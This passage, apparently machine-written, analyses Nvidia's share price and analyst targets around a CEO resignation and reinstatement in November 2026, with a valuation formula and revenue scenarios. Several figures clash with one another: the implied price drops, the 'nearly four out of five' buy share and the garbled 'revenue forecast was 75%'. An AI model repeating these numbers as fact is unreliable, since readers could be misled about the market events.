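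*NVIDIA Added About $1 Trillion in Minutes on Huang's Return* (Jadeja, 2026) reports that the average price target was $210 on November 24. The article also gives a target of $170.55, which is from the website 24/7 Wall St.'s own model, not a broker, and is close to the new UBS target only by coincidence.

Buy and sell ratings are less useful than targets. The Bull counted 38 strong buys, 10 buys and 13 holds, for an average of 4.41 on a five-point scale. That average implies there were no sell ratings. When nearly four out of five analysts recommend a share and none advises selling it, an unchanged buy rating is little evidence for the forecast.

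### Why a target can fall when earnings estimates rise

The simplest way to set a price target is to multiply expected EPS by a price-earnings ratio, or multiple:

price target = expected EPS × multiple

This comparison uses the example's earnings figures in place of UBS's own estimates. UBS's old target of $300 was about 19 times the $15.70 in earnings per share implied by Nvidia's August forecast. Its new target of $220 was about 13 times the $16.70 implied by the November forecast. The target fell by more than a quarter because the multiple fell 31%, while forecast earnings rose only 6%.

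The multiple depends on what happens after fiscal 2028. If a company pays out all of its profit, and that profit grows at a steady rate g, an investor who wants a yearly return of r should pay:

multiple = 1 ÷ (r − g)

| Required return | Long-run growth | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 16.7 |
| 11% | 4% | 14.3 |
| 11% | 2% | 11.1 |

Nvidia doesn't grow at a steady rate, so this formula alone isn't enough to value it. But the formula does show how sensitive the multiple is. Raising the required return by one point and lowering long-run growth by two points cuts the multiple by a third, even if next year's profit stays the same.

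Investors had two reasons in November to want a larger return from Nvidia's shares. Semblen's *AI and chip stocks fall before Nvidia earnings*, a day-by-day summary of news coverage, reports that almost all Federal Reserve policymakers expected further interest rate increases. Higher rates make safe bonds more attractive, so investors want a larger return from shares. They also want a larger return when they trust a company less, and The Wall Street Journal reported on November 17 that the Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating whether Nvidia had misled investors in its disclosures.

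Long-run growth is harder to judge. Kerravala noted that Nvidia's roadmap continues with a platform called Feynman in 2028, but a roadmap covers only what Nvidia plans to sell. If customers build so much in calendar 2027 that they need less in calendar 2028, revenue could fall right after a record fiscal 2028. An analyst who fears this could raise the fiscal 2028 estimate and lower the price target in the same note.

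### How the shares reacted

| Date (2026) | Nvidia's share price |
|---|---|
| November 12 | Opened at $151.00 and reached $164.34 by mid-afternoon |
| November 17, before the results | $156.14 |
| November 18 | Fell 2.9%, to about $151.60 |
| November 19 | Fell 3.3%, to about $146.60 |
| November 20 | About $125.50 |
| November 23, early trading | $160.54 |

The shares rose more than 2% in late trading on November 17 after Nvidia released its results, Oreskovic reported, and were up about 4% at one point, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia's Blowout Quarter Couldn't Lift Shares More Than 4% After Hours* (2026). They closed 2.9% lower the next day, Choe reported in *S&P 500 losing streak hits five days* (2026). By contrast, they had risen 4% after the August forecast.

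The November 20 price is calculated from the 27.89% jump that Jadeja reported for the day the board announced Huang's reinstatement. That price implies that the shares fell about 14% that Friday and a fifth in the three days after the results. The rebound added about $819 billion to Nvidia's market value, more than the revenue the company forecasts for fiscal 2028.

Nvidia's revenue forecast was 75% both before the slump and after the rebound. The 28% jump mostly reflects what investors think Huang's leadership is worth in later years. They may also have thought the forecast more likely to come true with him in charge, but that could justify only a small part of the jump, since most of the supply contracts and customers' sites for fiscal 2028 were already in place.

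The headline of 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Rises 8.8% Despite Jensen Huang Resignation and Board Probe* (2026) is misleading. 24/7 Wall St. measured the rise on November 12 from that morning's opening price, after the news had already pushed the shares down. Semblen counted six losing sessions in a row through November 19, the first of them on November 12, so the shares closed lower that day.

Oreskovic put the fall in Nvidia's share price before the results at more than 36% in a month, and The Bull put it at 28%, probably because they measured from different days. By November 13, the shares were on course for their sixth weekly decline in a row, so the slide began long before Huang resigned.

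Much of the movement in Nvidia's share price was not specific to the company. ABC15's *A wipeout for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) described a sell-off in companies that supply AI data centers on November 5, a week before the resignation. CP24's *More drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks drag the US market* (2026) reported that AI shares helped pull the S&P 500 down about 2% on November 16. Nvidia fell 4.1% that day, slightly less than the Philadelphia index of chip stocks. The Daily News' *Wall Street sees its longest losing streak since June* (2026) attributed the swings to doubts about how much strength the AI boom has left.

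Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reported that Nvidia and other AI stocks fell again on December 4, after Huang's return, and wiped out the market's gain for the week.

Commentators disagreed more about whether to buy Nvidia's shares than about its sales. After the results, Gene Munster said on CNBC that the stock was a buy and that the quarter would support chip stocks for months. On the same program, Dan Nathan cited the risk from export controls and investigations and advised selling whenever the price rose.

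At $156.14, Nvidia's shares traded at about nine times JPMorgan's fiscal 2028 earnings estimate of $17.20 per share. Earnings at that level would be an 11% yearly return on the price even if profit never grew again. Investors who paid so little must have doubted the estimate or expected profit to fall afterward. Their doubts were deeper at $125.50. At 13 times earnings, that price would correspond to EPS of only about $9.65, JPMorgan's estimate for the current year.

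### Is 75% too low or too high?

Morningstar made the best case for a higher number. It argued in August that a forecast limited by supply would be too low if suppliers expanded faster than Nvidia assumed, and that Nvidia often beats its guidance and then raises it. Nvidia raised the forecast three months later. Morningstar also cited high GPU rental prices and fast-growing use of AI models as signs that customers would buy more if they could. On this view, revenue would double if suppliers could meet all the demand Kress described in August.

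Analysts with lower estimates can accept everything Nvidia says about production and still doubt that customers will have the money. Morningstar thought the market expected the five largest hyperscalers to spend about $1.0 trillion in 2027, perhaps less, when Kress projected $1.3 trillion. If the market is right and Nvidia keeps its current share of that spending, its revenue would grow about 59%, as calculated earlier.

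| Assumption | Growth | Revenue | EPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers spend $1.0 trillion, others buy as forecast | 59% | $672 billion | $15.00 |
| Consensus just before November 17 | 65% | $699 billion | $15.70 |
| Nvidia's forecast | 75% | $741 billion | $16.70 |
| Suppliers meet all of customers' plans | 100% | $847 billion | $19.35 |

The two sides therefore differ mainly on how much customers can spend in 2027, and recent market evidence on this is mixed. Alphabet's and Amazon's shares fell after their October results, partly because of their spending. But on November 19, while Nvidia's shares were falling, the AI lab Anthropic closed its first day of trading about 17% above its offer price, according to Semblen. Investors were still willing to fund at least one of the labs whose spending the forecast depends on.

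The first and third rows differ by $69 billion in revenue but only about 10% in earnings. Even an analyst who expects hyperscalers to spend $1.0 trillion would estimate EPS of $15.00, and the shares cost little more than eight times that on November 20. A shortfall in hyperscaler spending next year would reduce earnings too little to explain such a low price. Investors who sold at $125.50 were probably more worried about Nvidia's profits after fiscal 2028.
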